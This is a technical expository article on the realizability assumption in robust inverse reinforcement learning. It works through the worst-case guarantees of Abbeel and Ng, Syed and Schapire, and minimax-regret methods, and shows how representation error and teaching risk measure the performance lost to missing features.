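# Realizability of the reward class in robust inverse reinforcement learning

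## Reward learning and the realizability assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Biologists have used it to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify in a formula. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so one branch of the field, robust IRL, looks for decisions that do acceptably well under all the reward functions that remain possible. It considers only reward functions in a class chosen in advance. Realizability is the assumption that the true reward function belongs to that class.

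### Driving as a decision problem

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world partly subject to chance. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next under each action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. One example is the highway driving simulator that Abbeel and Ng (2004) built for *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which a car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Three of the driver's five actions steer the car into one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road to the left or right. Because the car's speed is fixed, driving off the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

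A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of that sequence is the discounted sum

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The simulator takes ten steps a second, so with γ = 0.99, a collision ten seconds (100 steps) ahead weighs about 37 per cent as much as a collision now. The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

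Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy, but the reward can be hard to specify. For driving, Abbeel and Ng list following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Although they can drive, they do not believe they could confidently specify how to weigh these against each other. In IRL, the learner receives the MDP without its reward, together with demonstrations (trajectories recorded from an expert policy π_E), and has to infer the true reward R*. The "expert" need not drive well. In Abbeel and Ng's experiments, one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one that involved hitting as many other cars as possible.

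### Why demonstrations leave many rewards possible

Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They identified its main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

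Often several rewards fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. This is called partial identifiability. Suppose a driver keeps to the right lane on a road where that lane is also the emptiest. The driver may like the right lane, dislike being close to other cars, or have some mixture of the two preferences. Watching the driver for longer on the same road will not separate these explanations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterises this ambiguity for demonstrations and several other kinds of data.

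How much harm this ambiguity does depends on how the learned reward is used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard models of behaviour the ambiguity is unproblematic as long as the reward is used only in the environment where it was inferred, but that nothing guarantees a safe transfer to a new environment. Both explanations of the right-lane driver lead to the same driving on the original road, but they lead to different driving on a road where lorries fill the right lane, and the learner has no evidence about which to follow.

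The rewards in the class that fit the demonstrations make up the consistent set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, who call it the feasible set, write it for an exactly optimal expert as

C = { r : J(π_E; r) = J*(r) },

where J(π; r) is the value of policy π under reward r and J*(r) is the best value any policy can reach under r. If the expert may fall short of the optimum by up to t, the condition loosens to J(π_E; r) ≥ J*(r) − t. Other evidence, such as a person's statement that one trajectory is at least as good as another, yields a set of its own, and the learner keeps the intersection.

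Most existing algorithms, Lazzati and Metelli observe, then take an arbitrary member of C and act as though it were the truth. They propose choosing the action, policy or estimate x that minimises the worst loss over the whole set:

minimise over x: max over r in C of L(r, x).

When x is a policy and the loss is its shortfall from the optimum, J*(r) − J(x; r), this rule is minimax regret. The related maximin policy maximizes worst-case value instead of minimizing worst-case shortfall. The two policies can differ, because the maximin policy may depend mainly on a reward under which every policy does badly and choosing a better one gains little.

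One of their examples shows how such a rule limits error. A simulated person, Alice, cares about three kinds of object along a three-lane road, with true weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. From six pieces of feedback, the learner has to estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value is 0.39, but the rewards consistent with the feedback give values from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward in that set could be wrong by about 1.64. The bound is loose, since the feedback doesn't settle even the sign of Alice's preference, but the learner can compute it without knowing her weights.

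### The reward class and the feature span

Reward learning presupposes a reward class, the set of reward functions the learner considers. This class is usually linear. A designer picks k features φ(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s)), each a number between 0 and 1 that describes the state, and the learner considers weighted sums w·φ(s). The set of all such sums is the feature span. Abbeel and Ng gave their driving learner 15 features. Five indicate which lane the car is in (driving off the road on either side counts as a lane), and ten record the distance to the closest car in that lane, rounded to a car length.

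Realizability then says that for some allowed weight vector w*,

R*(s) = w*·φ(s) in every state s.

Abbeel and Ng allow any w* whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1, which mostly fixes the scale of the reward. Also forbidding negative weights would make the class smaller and the realizability assumption stronger. A true reward outside the class causes no problem if it differs from a reward in the class only by a constant, because adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes the value of every policy equally.

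What the assumption buys is a large simplification. Since the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, the value of a policy becomes

E[ Σ γᵗ R*(sₜ) ] = w* · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w*·μ(π).

The vector μ(π), the expected discounted total of each feature, holds the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same μ have the same value under every reward in the span, whichever of those rewards is true, so a learner can do as well as the expert without ever finding w*. The worst-case algorithms of Abbeel and Ng, and later of Syed and Schapire, build on this fact. When a demonstrator drove in the considerate style, the entry for the right lane was 0.598 and the entry for collisions was zero to four decimal places. The learned controller scored 0.604 and 0.0001. (The lane entries sum to one, so they read as shares of driving time.)

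Without realizability, the same comparison needs far more information. Skalse and Abate explain that the value of a policy under an arbitrary reward is the inner product of that reward with the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. Feature expectations compress the occupancy measure into k numbers, which are enough for the comparison only if the features capture everything the true reward depends on.

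None of the 15 driving features records lane changes, which are on Abbeel and Ng's own list. Suppose two drivers on an empty road each spend half their discounted driving time in the middle lane and half in the right, one by moving over once and the other by swerving across every second. Their feature expectations are identical, but a passenger who hates swerving would rate them very differently. No weighting of the 15 features can express that preference, so the passenger's reward lies outside the feature span, which is what reward-class misspecification means.

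Abbeel and Ng call the assumption "fairly unrestrictive" if the features are rich enough, and point out that the span would contain every reward if there were one feature for every state-action pair. They also remark that a small part of the reward lying outside the span reduces performance by only a correspondingly small amount. Both remarks are correct, but a designer can't use them to determine whether a particular list of 15 features is rich enough or how much of the reward lies outside its span.

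### Three different errors

"Misspecification" is a loose term in this literature. In an AI Alignment Forum post, Steinhardt and Evans use it for any case in which the true model is outside the family of models being considered. An IRL system contains several models, so it can be misspecified in at least three ways, which require different fixes.

**The true reward is outside the reward class.** *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm down because she wants cups kept close to the table. None of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance from the table, so none matches what she wants. The swerving case is another example. More demonstrations cannot fix either case, because the true reward is not among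 the candidates.

Inference can fail even when the reward class is adequate, because a learner also needs a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, and that model can be wrong. Skalse and Abate list three standard models, in which the agent acts optimally, picks better actions with higher probability (Boltzmann rationality), or maximises return plus a bonus for randomness (maximal causal entropy). People fit none of them exactly. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last day, even though she cares about it. The learner must infer one number, how much she values finishing the task, and the candidates include high values, so the reward class is adequate. Yet after watching her wait for six days, a learner that assumes optimal choice with some noise is very confident that she does not care. A learner that allows for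 hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight immediate costs, never becomes that confident.

**The learner cannot represent the expert's policy.** Methods that copy behaviour without estimating a reward need a policy class that contains π_E. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with several rivals on a 128 by 128 grid, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. The true reward was constant within each region, so it lay in the span of the features. Two of the rival methods copied the expert with a policy that used a single rule in each region, and they never reached the expert's performance however many trajectories they saw. An expert crossing a region towards a goal has to act differently in different cells, which such a policy cannot do. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) states reward realizability and policy realizability as separate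 assumptions, alongside a third for the expert's value function.

These errors can be hard to tell apart. When a person's input fits no candidate reward well, a learner whose behaviour model includes a noise term can attribute the poor fit to human error. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method for detecting a missing objective can make this mistake, and that the mistake becomes more likely as the set of candidate rewards grows more expressive. In the highway case, a demonstrator who stays behind a slow car to avoid changing lanes may appear to be a mediocre driver.

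### What a worst case over a set covers

The robust rule rests on one inequality. For any choice x,

L(R*, x) ≤ max over r in C of L(r, x),

and Lazzati and Metelli derive it from the premise that R* belongs to C. Given the premise, the inequality is immediate: the largest loss over a set is at least as large as the loss at any one member. If R* is not in C, the right-hand side is still a perfectly computable number, but it no longer limits the loss that anyone will suffer. Minimising it protects against doubt about which member of C is true. It gives no protection against the truth lying elsewhere.

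The true reward R* can be missing from C either because it was never in the reward class or because a faulty behaviour model ruled it out, as with the woman and her deadline. More demonstrations fix neither problem, because each one can only remove rewards from C. The reported worst case therefore shrinks or stays the same, and a shrinking worst case looks like progress even if R* is not in C.

A designer also cannot count on the set C becoming empty as a warning. If the class allows all weights to be zero, C always contains at least the zero reward, which is consistent with any behaviour. Replacing the set with a probability distribution does not remove the difficulty. Bobu and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods, which start from a prior over the candidate rewards and update it on the evidence, weigh the candidates against one another but do not test whether any of them is right.

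The same question arises when someone infers an AI system's goal from its behavior. The behavior serves as the demonstrations, and the observer must start with a set of goals the system might have. A precaution that works for every goal in the set is guaranteed to work for the system's actual goal only if the set includes that goal.

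## How worst-case guarantees use the assumption

Proofs of worst-case guarantees in inverse reinforcement learning tend to be short, and the line that uses realizability is easy to miss. In Abbeel and Ng's proof, that line is a substitution made before the main argument begins.

### Matching the expert's feature expectations

The earlier formula for a policy's value, J(π; R*) = w*·μ(π), replaces R*(s) with w*·φ(s), which realizability permits. The two expressions need to be equal only in states that the expert or the learner reaches, but a designer who doesn't yet know which states the learner will reach has to assume they are equal everywhere.

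Now suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Writing μ_E for μ(π_E),

|J(π_E; R*) − J(π̃; R*)| = |w*·(μ_E − μ(π̃))| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ_E − μ(π̃)‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds by Cauchy–Schwarz, since the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so ‖w*‖ is also at most 1. Both steps hold for every allowed w*, so the bound does too.

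For the considerate driving style, for example, Abbeel and Ng report the feature expectations of the demonstrator and the learned controller for six of the 15 features. The two vectors are about 0.051 apart on those six, with the lane entries measured as shares of driving time. The controller's average reward per step is therefore within 0.051 of the demonstrator's under any allowed reward that depends only on those features. The largest gap is in the left lane (13 per cent of the time against 9), so the average reward would differ by 0.042 for a passenger who cares only about the left lane. The guarantee gives no bound for a passenger who hates lane changes, because no choice of w represents that preference.

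Matching feature expectations is enough, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also notes, and the learner need not recover w*. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory gives no guarantee about the weights their algorithm produces. In one of their experiments, the demonstrator drove in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weights for the selected controller included a small positive reward for collisions (0.0094), which was not part of the intended style. The controller still matched the demonstrator closely. It also stayed in the middle lane all the time, and its feature expectation for collisions was 0.054, compared with the demonstrator's 0.060.

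### The max-margin loop

It remains to find a policy that matches. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm assembles one from a series of provisional rewards:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

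Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, since it looks for a reward under which the expert does better than every policy the learner has tried. Geometrically, it finds the plane that best separates μ_E from the feature expectations of those policies, which is the same optimisation a support vector machine performs to separate two groups of data points.

When the loop stops, every weight vector of length at most 1 has some policy in the collection that comes within ε of the expert. But different weight vectors may favour different policies, and the learner doesn't know w*. One remedy is for the learner to draw a policy at random at the start of each run and follow it throughout. It chooses the probabilities to bring the mixture's feature expectations as close as possible to μ_E. That distance is at most ε, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies. A mixture of k + 1 policies always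 suffices.

The other remedy is to let the designer test the policies and pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did in the driving experiments after 30 iterations. Testing also has a benefit that the theorem does not cover, because a person watching the controllers can reject one that swerves even though none of the features measures swerving.

The loop stops after a number of iterations of order

k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ),

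because each new policy shrinks the remaining distance to μ_E by at least a fixed factor for as long as that distance exceeds ε. The learner also has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations, and for the whole procedure to succeed with probability 1 − δ it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. With 15 features, a 5 per cent chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, this comes to roughly 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng used one two-minute drive per style, so the bound is very cautious. Its attraction is that the number of states does not appear in it. A designer can make the road longer or the traffic denser without asking for more demonstrations, provided the list of features stays the same.

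Both bounds concern how well the learner can match μ_E, and they hold whatever the expert's reward is. They relate to R* only when w*·φ is substituted for it.

Step 4 also assumes that the learner can compute an optimal policy for any reward it is given, which requires a simulator or knowledge of the transition probabilities. Viano and colleagues prove that realizability of the reward is not enough for a learner without such knowledge, even when the reward class contains only the true reward.

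### A game against nature

The bound above limits the difference between expert and learner in both directions. A learner with a poor teacher therefore ends up about as poor as the teacher. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by turning the problem into a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ (a probability distribution over ordinary policies), and an imaginary opponent, nature, chooses the weights so as to make the learner look as bad as possible beside the expert. The value of the game is

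v* = max over ψ: min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

Nature has a narrower choice of weights than in Abbeel and Ng's setting. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, while the features may now range from −1 to 1.

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has the same value if nature chooses its weights first. The learner then faces an ordinary decision problem with a known reward, and an optimal policy for that problem does at least as well as the expert.

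A weighted average can't fall below its smallest entry, so nature does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner is furthest behind the expert, or least far ahead. The value of the game, v*, is therefore the largest lead over the expert that any policy can secure on its worst feature. It is positive exactly when some policy beats the expert on every feature. Syed's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010), uses this observation to solve the game with a single linear program.

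Syed and Schapire's algorithm plays the game repeatedly, starting with equal weights on all the features. In each round, the learner computes an optimal policy for the current weights. The algorithm then multiplies each feature's weight by a number below 1, which is smaller the further the learner's policy is ahead of the expert on that feature. After normalisation, the features on which the learner lags have a larger share of the total weight, so they count for more when the learner computes its next policy. After T rounds, the learner mixes all T policies in equal proportions. The number of rounds needed grows with log k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k.

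Syed's thesis sets out the proof of the guarantee in three lines:

J(ψ; R*) − J(π_E; R*) = w*·μ(ψ) − w*·μ_E  (R* is in the feature span)

≥ min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]  (w* is one of the weight vectors open to nature)

≥ v* − error  (property of the algorithm).

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The last line is a fact about repeated games and holds for any list of features, good or bad. Realizability supports the two lines before it, and they use different parts of it. The equality needs the features to be the right ones, as in Abbeel and Ng's proof. The first inequality needs w* to have no negative entries, so the designer must also know the sign of every feature, that is, whether more of it is better or worse. (The full version of the theorem, which Syed and Schapire prove for approximate computations, has a further term for rewards that lie near the span but not in it.)

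### What the sign assumption buys

In Syed and Schapire's driving test, a car moves through random traffic on a three-lane highway. The features are speed, absence of collisions and staying on the road, each coded so that higher values are better. One expert drives at top speed, indifferent to collisions, and hits other cars 1.1 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, a simpler variant of their max-margin method, matches both the expert's speed and its collision rate. Syed and Schapire's learner drives just as fast but collides 0.5 times a second.

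Slowing down would have prevented more crashes, but the reward might put all its weight on speed, and then any slower policy would do worse than the expert. This is also why v* is zero in this test, since the expert already drives at top speed and no policy can go faster. The theorem guaranteed only that the learner would do no worse than the expert. The halved collision rate goes beyond that guarantee and is an improvement under every reward in the class that gives collisions any weight.

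A second expert drives slowly and tries to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road incidents a second. The learner can beat this expert on all three features. It drives at medium speed with no collisions or off-road incidents, and it does the same when it has no expert to watch.

All of this depends on the signs of the weights. Suppose the passenger in the second case gets carsick and wants above all to go slowly, so the true reward is the speed feature with a weight of −1. This reward lies in the feature span but outside Syed and Schapire's class. The speed feature is 1/2 at slow speed and 3/4 at medium speed, so the reckless expert earns −0.5 per step and the improved learner earns −0.75. The learner does worse than the expert even though the calculated value of the game is still above zero.

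A designer who is unsure of the sign of a feature's weight can list the feature twice, once as it is and once negated. Syed and Schapire recommend this, and it at most doubles the number of features. It also removes the guaranteed gain over the expert. If speed and negative speed are both on the list, any lead on one is an equal deficit on the other, and the worst-case weights fall on the deficit. The learner's smallest lead therefore cannot be above zero, so v* is exactly zero. Syed proves that an optimal policy in such a game must match the expert exactly on the doubled feature. If every feature is doubled, the policy must match the expert on all of them, so the algorithm only imitates the expert.

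Syed describes the two ends of this range. At one end, the learner has a single feature of known sign, so it effectively knows the reward and can ignore the expert. At the other end, there is one feature for each state, plus all the negations, which makes realizability trivially true but forces the learner to copy the expert's state visits. Adversarial imitation methods, with their very large reward classes, are closer to this second end. Syed also shows that rescaling a feature, such as switching speed from miles to kilometres per hour, can change which policy is best in the worst case, even though it changes no sign and leaves the span the same.

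In the thesis, Syed also measured how much the learner gains over its demonstrator when the reward weights are not chosen adversarially. He took three demonstrators, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the others, and scored them and the learners under 10,000 random weight vectors. The fast demonstrator averaged 8.25, and the learner that had watched it averaged 9.83. The linear program, which has the same theoretical guarantee, averaged 8.84. The learner's lead was even larger for the other two demonstrators. This is fair evidence that the game-playing method does better than its worst case. But the true rewards in the test were all weighted sums of the same three features, so the test doesn't show how the method would do for a passenger who cares about something else.

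### Minimax regret over a set of rewards

Syed and Schapire compare each policy with the expert. Other robust criteria keep the worst case over rewards but change the comparison. They choose π to maximise

min over r in C of [ J(π; r) − b(r) ],

where the benchmark b(r) is the expert's value J(π_E; r) in Syed and Schapire's game, zero for the maximin policy, and the best achievable value J*(r) for minimax regret.

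The benchmark can change which policy a worst-case rule selects. Suppose policy A earns 1 under one candidate reward and 2 under another, while policy B earns 0 and 10. The maximin rule selects A because its worst result is 1, compared with 0 for B. Minimax regret selects B because it is never more than 1 short of the better policy, whereas A can be 8 short. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, favour regret because it penalizes a policy under a reward only if some other policy would have done better under that same reward.

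They start with a user who can't state a reward precisely. The set C of possible rewards may come from a domain expert's limits, the user's answers to questions, or observed behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning. It need not involve features. In most of their experiments, C is a box, with lower and upper limits on the reward of each state-action pair. If δ is the smallest achievable maximum regret and R* is in C, no policy can beat the minimax-regret policy by more than δ under the true reward. This is Lazzati and Metelli's inequality with regret as the loss. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, a 2012 paper on the same problem, states the bound for any reward in the set and makes the premise explicit by confining the uncertainty to that set. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*,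 extend minimax regret to problems where the transition probabilities are also uncertain, and they too start with sets that contain the true parameters.

Regan and Boutilier compute the policy with a loop that resembles Abbeel and Ng's. They find the best policy against a short list of rewards, search C for the reward under which that policy has the greatest regret, add it to the list, and repeat until the search finds no reward worse for the policy than those already listed. The search takes the most computation. Their follow-up, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. Regan and Boutilier speed up the search there by comparing only against policies that are optimal for at least one reward in C.

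The number of such policies depends mostly on how many independent numbers define the reward. In problems with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found about 2 on average when the reward had two dimensions, 760 when it had six and 6,116 when it had eight. Listing them took about a second with two dimensions and over 22 hours with eight. This is a practical reason to keep the reward class small, apart from whether it contains the true reward.

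The 2009 experiments also show that a robust method may need to learn only a little of R*. The procedure asks the user whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its interval, concentrating on states that the current policy or its strongest alternative visits often. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proves the policy optimal for every reward function the intervals still allowed. At that point the intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total length.

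Regan and Boutilier used the true reward to answer the questions, so no answer was wrong. Real users sometimes make mistakes, but Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. A wrong answer discards the half of an interval that contains the true value, and no later question can restore it. The maximum regret can still fall to zero, and the procedure then certifies a policy as optimal for a set of rewards that excludes the user's.

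## How much performance a missing feature can cost

Abbeel and Ng claim a "graceful degradation" of performance when the true reward lies just outside the feature span. Suppose R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + ε(s), where the residual ε(s) is the part of the reward that the features cannot express. The learner then falls short of the expert's performance by at most an extra O(‖ε‖∞), where ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute value of the residual at any state. The O notation omits a constant factor, which is about 200 when the discount factor is 0.99.

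### Representation error

Syed and Schapire give the constant explicitly. They define the representation error of a list of features as

ε_R = min over w: max over s of |R*(s) − w·φ(s)|,

where w ranges over the allowed weights. In words, it is the residual at the worst state, after choosing the weights that make this worst residual as small as possible. Their performance guarantee contains the term 2ε_R/(1−γ), which takes only a few lines to derive.

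Let ŵ be the best-fitting weights and let e(s) = R*(s) − ŵ·φ(s), so that |e(s)| ≤ ε_R in every state. For any policy π,

J(π; R*) = ŵ·μ(π) + E[ Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) ].

The last term is a discounted sum of numbers between −ε_R and ε_R, so it lies between −ε_R/(1−γ) and ε_R/(1−γ). In the worst case the learner's policy ψ gets the lower limit and the expert gets the upper one. Therefore

J(ψ; R*) − J(π_E; R*) ≥ ŵ·μ(ψ) − ŵ·μ_E − 2ε_R/(1−γ).

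Both earlier proofs then hold with ŵ in place of w*. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε loses at most ε + 2ε_R/(1−γ). A learner that plays the game against nature is guaranteed at least v* minus the sum of its usual error and 2ε_R/(1−γ).

More computing time or demonstrations cannot reduce the new term, 2ε_R/(1−γ). In Syed and Schapire's theorem, the designer chooses a total error, and the theorem gives a number of rounds and demonstrations sufficient to achieve it. Those numbers depend on what remains of the total after subtracting the new term and smaller terms for approximate computation and for cutting trajectories short. If nothing remains, the theorem does not guarantee the chosen error for any number of rounds or demonstrations.

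If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, a range of 200. With a representation error of 0.05, the bound allows a loss of up to 10, or 5 per cent of that range. This percentage is the same for every discount factor because the range, 2/(1−γ), grows at the same rate as the bound. To this extent, "graceful" is a fair description.

But the policies a designer chooses between rarely span the whole range. A loss of 10 is 0.1 per step on average, about twice the 0.051 bound on the loss from imperfect matching in the considerate driving style.

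The bound is also nearly exact in the worst case. For example, two roads leaving a junction may have the same lanes and traffic, so that every feature takes the same value on both. One runs along the coast and the other inland, and the passenger's reward is 0.1 higher per step on the coast road. Any weights give the two roads the same score, so the best fit is 0.05 too low on the coast road and 0.05 too high on the inland road. The expert takes the coast road and stays on it. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations exactly may still take the inland road, and it then loses 0.1 on every step after the first, which comes to 9.9.

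### When the worst state is a poor guide

Suppose that the features express the true reward everywhere except at one state, where every feature is zero and the true reward is −1. Any choice of weights gives that state a score of 0, so ε_R = 1. The bound then permits a loss of 200, which is the whole range of returns, so it is uninformative even if a driver reaches that state only once in a lifetime.

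Keeping track of visits gives a finer estimate. Let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits a policy makes to state s. The residual then contributes

Σ over s of [ d_E(s) − d_ψ(s) ] e(s)

to the learner's loss. If both policies spend at most a thousandth of their discounted time in the troublesome state, the contribution is at most 0.1 instead of 200. A designer can estimate the expert's visits from the demonstrations. The learner's visits are harder to limit in advance, since no feature marks the state and the learner has no reason to avoid it. A designer who knew which state to watch could check the finished policy, but such a designer could also have added the feature.

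The formula also shows that some large residuals are harmless. Suppose the passenger hates rain and no feature records the weather. The car's driving does not affect the weather, so the learner and the expert meet the same expected amount of rain, and the two contributions cancel. More generally, a residual does not harm a feature-matching learner if its expected discounted total is the same under every policy, although the representation error still counts it in full.

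The representation error ε_R also includes errors in the sign of a feature's weight. For the carsick passenger, the true reward at top speed is −1, but with the car on the road and no collision, every weighting that Syed and Schapire permit gives at least 0.5. The representation error is therefore 1.5, and the bound allows a loss of 3 per step, even though the passenger's reward varies only between −1 and −0.5. Adding the negated speed feature to the list reduces ε_R to zero.

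### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure the performance lost to a missing feature differently. Their example is a human driver who judges a situation by high-level features and teaches a car that has only cameras and distance sensors. The true reward is w*·φ(s), where φ is the teacher's full list of features and w* has length 1. The learner observes Aφ(s) instead of φ(s). The matrix A, which they call the learner's worldview, may delete some features or blend several into one. Because the true reward is linear in the teacher's features, realizability can fail only for the learner's.

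Some changes in feature expectations make no difference to what the learner observes. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, which form the kernel of A. The teaching risk is the most that the true reward can change along such a vector of length at most 1:

ρ(A; w*) = max of w*·v, over v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The teaching risk also equals the length of the part of w* that lies in the kernel of A, so it is always between 0 and 1. When A only deletes features, the risk is the length of the vector of deleted weights. For example, if a passenger gives speed a weight of 0.8 and lane changes a weight of −0.6, a car that cannot detect lane changes has a teaching risk of 0.6, one that cannot detect speed has a risk of 0.8, and one that detects both has a risk of zero.

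Their main theorem concerns a learner whose policy π_L comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations as the learner measures them, that is, ‖A(μ_E − μ(π_L))‖ < ε. Its true performance then satisfies

|J(π_E; R*) − J(π_L; R*)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π).

The diameter, diam μ(Π), is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The factor σ(A) is the smallest amount by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to its kernel, and it equals 1 if A only deletes features.

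To prove this, Haug and colleagues split the difference μ_E − μ(π_L) into a part in the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The learner can detect the perpendicular part, which is at most ε/σ(A) long because A maps it to a vector shorter than ε. Since w* has length 1, this part changes the return by at most its own length. The part in the kernel can be as long as the diameter, and by definition each unit of it changes the return by at most ρ. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

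Better matching reduces ε but does not change the other term, just as more data does not change 2ε_R/(1−γ). At a teaching risk of 1, the theorem adds no information, because the returns of any two policies already differ by at most the diameter.

### Five cells in a row

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells whose rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, up to a common scale. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. Each cell has its own feature, but the learner observes only the central cell's. The central cell's true weight is zero, so w* lies entirely in the kernel and the teaching risk is 1.

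The best policy moves to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image moves to the left-hand end and alternates between the first two. Both policies visit the central cell equally often, so a learner that matches feature expectations may learn either. With γ = 0.9 and the listed rewards, the best policy has a value of about 6.2 and its mirror image about −6.2. The representation error is 1 here, so the other bound also gives no useful guarantee.

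A teacher who knows about the mismatch can improve the learner's worst result by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. Suppose the teacher goes to the central cell and then alternates between it and the cell to its right. The only other deterministic policy with the same visits to the centre alternates between the centre and the cell to its left. These two policies have values of about 2.1 and −2.1, so the learner's worst result improves from −6.2 to −2.1. Optimal demonstrations are therefore not always the safest for a learner that lacks a feature, but a teacher can only use this fact if they know which features the learner has.

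### What happened on larger grids

Haug and colleagues also measured how much performance learners lose in experiments. They used 20 by 20 grids divided into 100 square regions, with one feature per region and random reward weights. For each number of learner features from 1 to 100, they drew five random worldview matrices. Each learner used Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm to match an optimal policy. They scored the resulting policy on a scale from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best, and repeated the experiment with three discount factors.

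Scores varied less as the teaching risk fell, which supports treating the risk as a measure of how badly a learner could perform. But many learners scored well, with little variation, even at fairly high risk, and Haug and colleagues conclude that their bound is "overly conservative in general".

Some of this slack comes from the geometry of the grid. Every state has exactly one feature on, so the feature expectations of two policies can be up to √2/(1−γ) apart. Their returns, however, differ by at most the gap between the largest and smallest reward weights, divided by 1−γ. For a random unit vector with 100 entries, that gap is typically about 0.5. If the diameter of the set of feature expectations is near its upper limit, the theorem's bound is uninformative once the risk exceeds roughly 0.35. A random worldview with ℓ of the 100 dimensions has a risk of about √(1 − ℓ/100), so a learner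 needs around 88 dimensions for the bound to be informative.

The discount factor also mattered. With little discounting, learners did well even when the risk was high. Haug and colleagues explain that a patient agent only needs to know where one rewarding region is, even a distant one, because it has time to get there and stay. An agent that discounts heavily must find high rewards near its starting point, so it needs to know more about where they are. The theorem does not predict this pattern, because its second term grows as γ approaches 1, at roughly the same rate as the range of returns.

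These results apply to grids with randomly scattered rewards. Such a grid usually has several good regions, so a learner that misses one can go to another. The five-cell row offers no alternative, and neither does a road where the passenger cares about only one thing and the car has no sensor for it.

### Comparing the two measures

Representation error can be calculated for any true reward and any list of features, whereas teaching risk requires a second, fuller list that contains everything the reward depends on. Both require knowing the true reward, R*. That is reasonable for Haug and colleagues' teacher, who knows R* and wants to decide which features to add, but a designer trying to infer the reward cannot compute either.

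The representation error and the teaching risk also differ in that only the representation error depends on whether the missing features can be active together. Suppose the learner lacks 100 features, each with a weight of 0.06, so that the teaching risk is 0.6. The residual never exceeds 0.06 if only one of these features can be active at a time, but it can reach 6 if they can all be active together. The teaching risk is the same in both cases, so any difference between them has to appear in the diameter.

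Unlike 2ε_R/(1−γ), the diameter accounts for how far policies can change the feature expectations. Haug and colleagues take it over all directions, although their proof needs only the distance between policies along the directions the learner misses. With that smaller distance, a missing rain feature would add nothing to the bound, and a rarely visited state would add very little.

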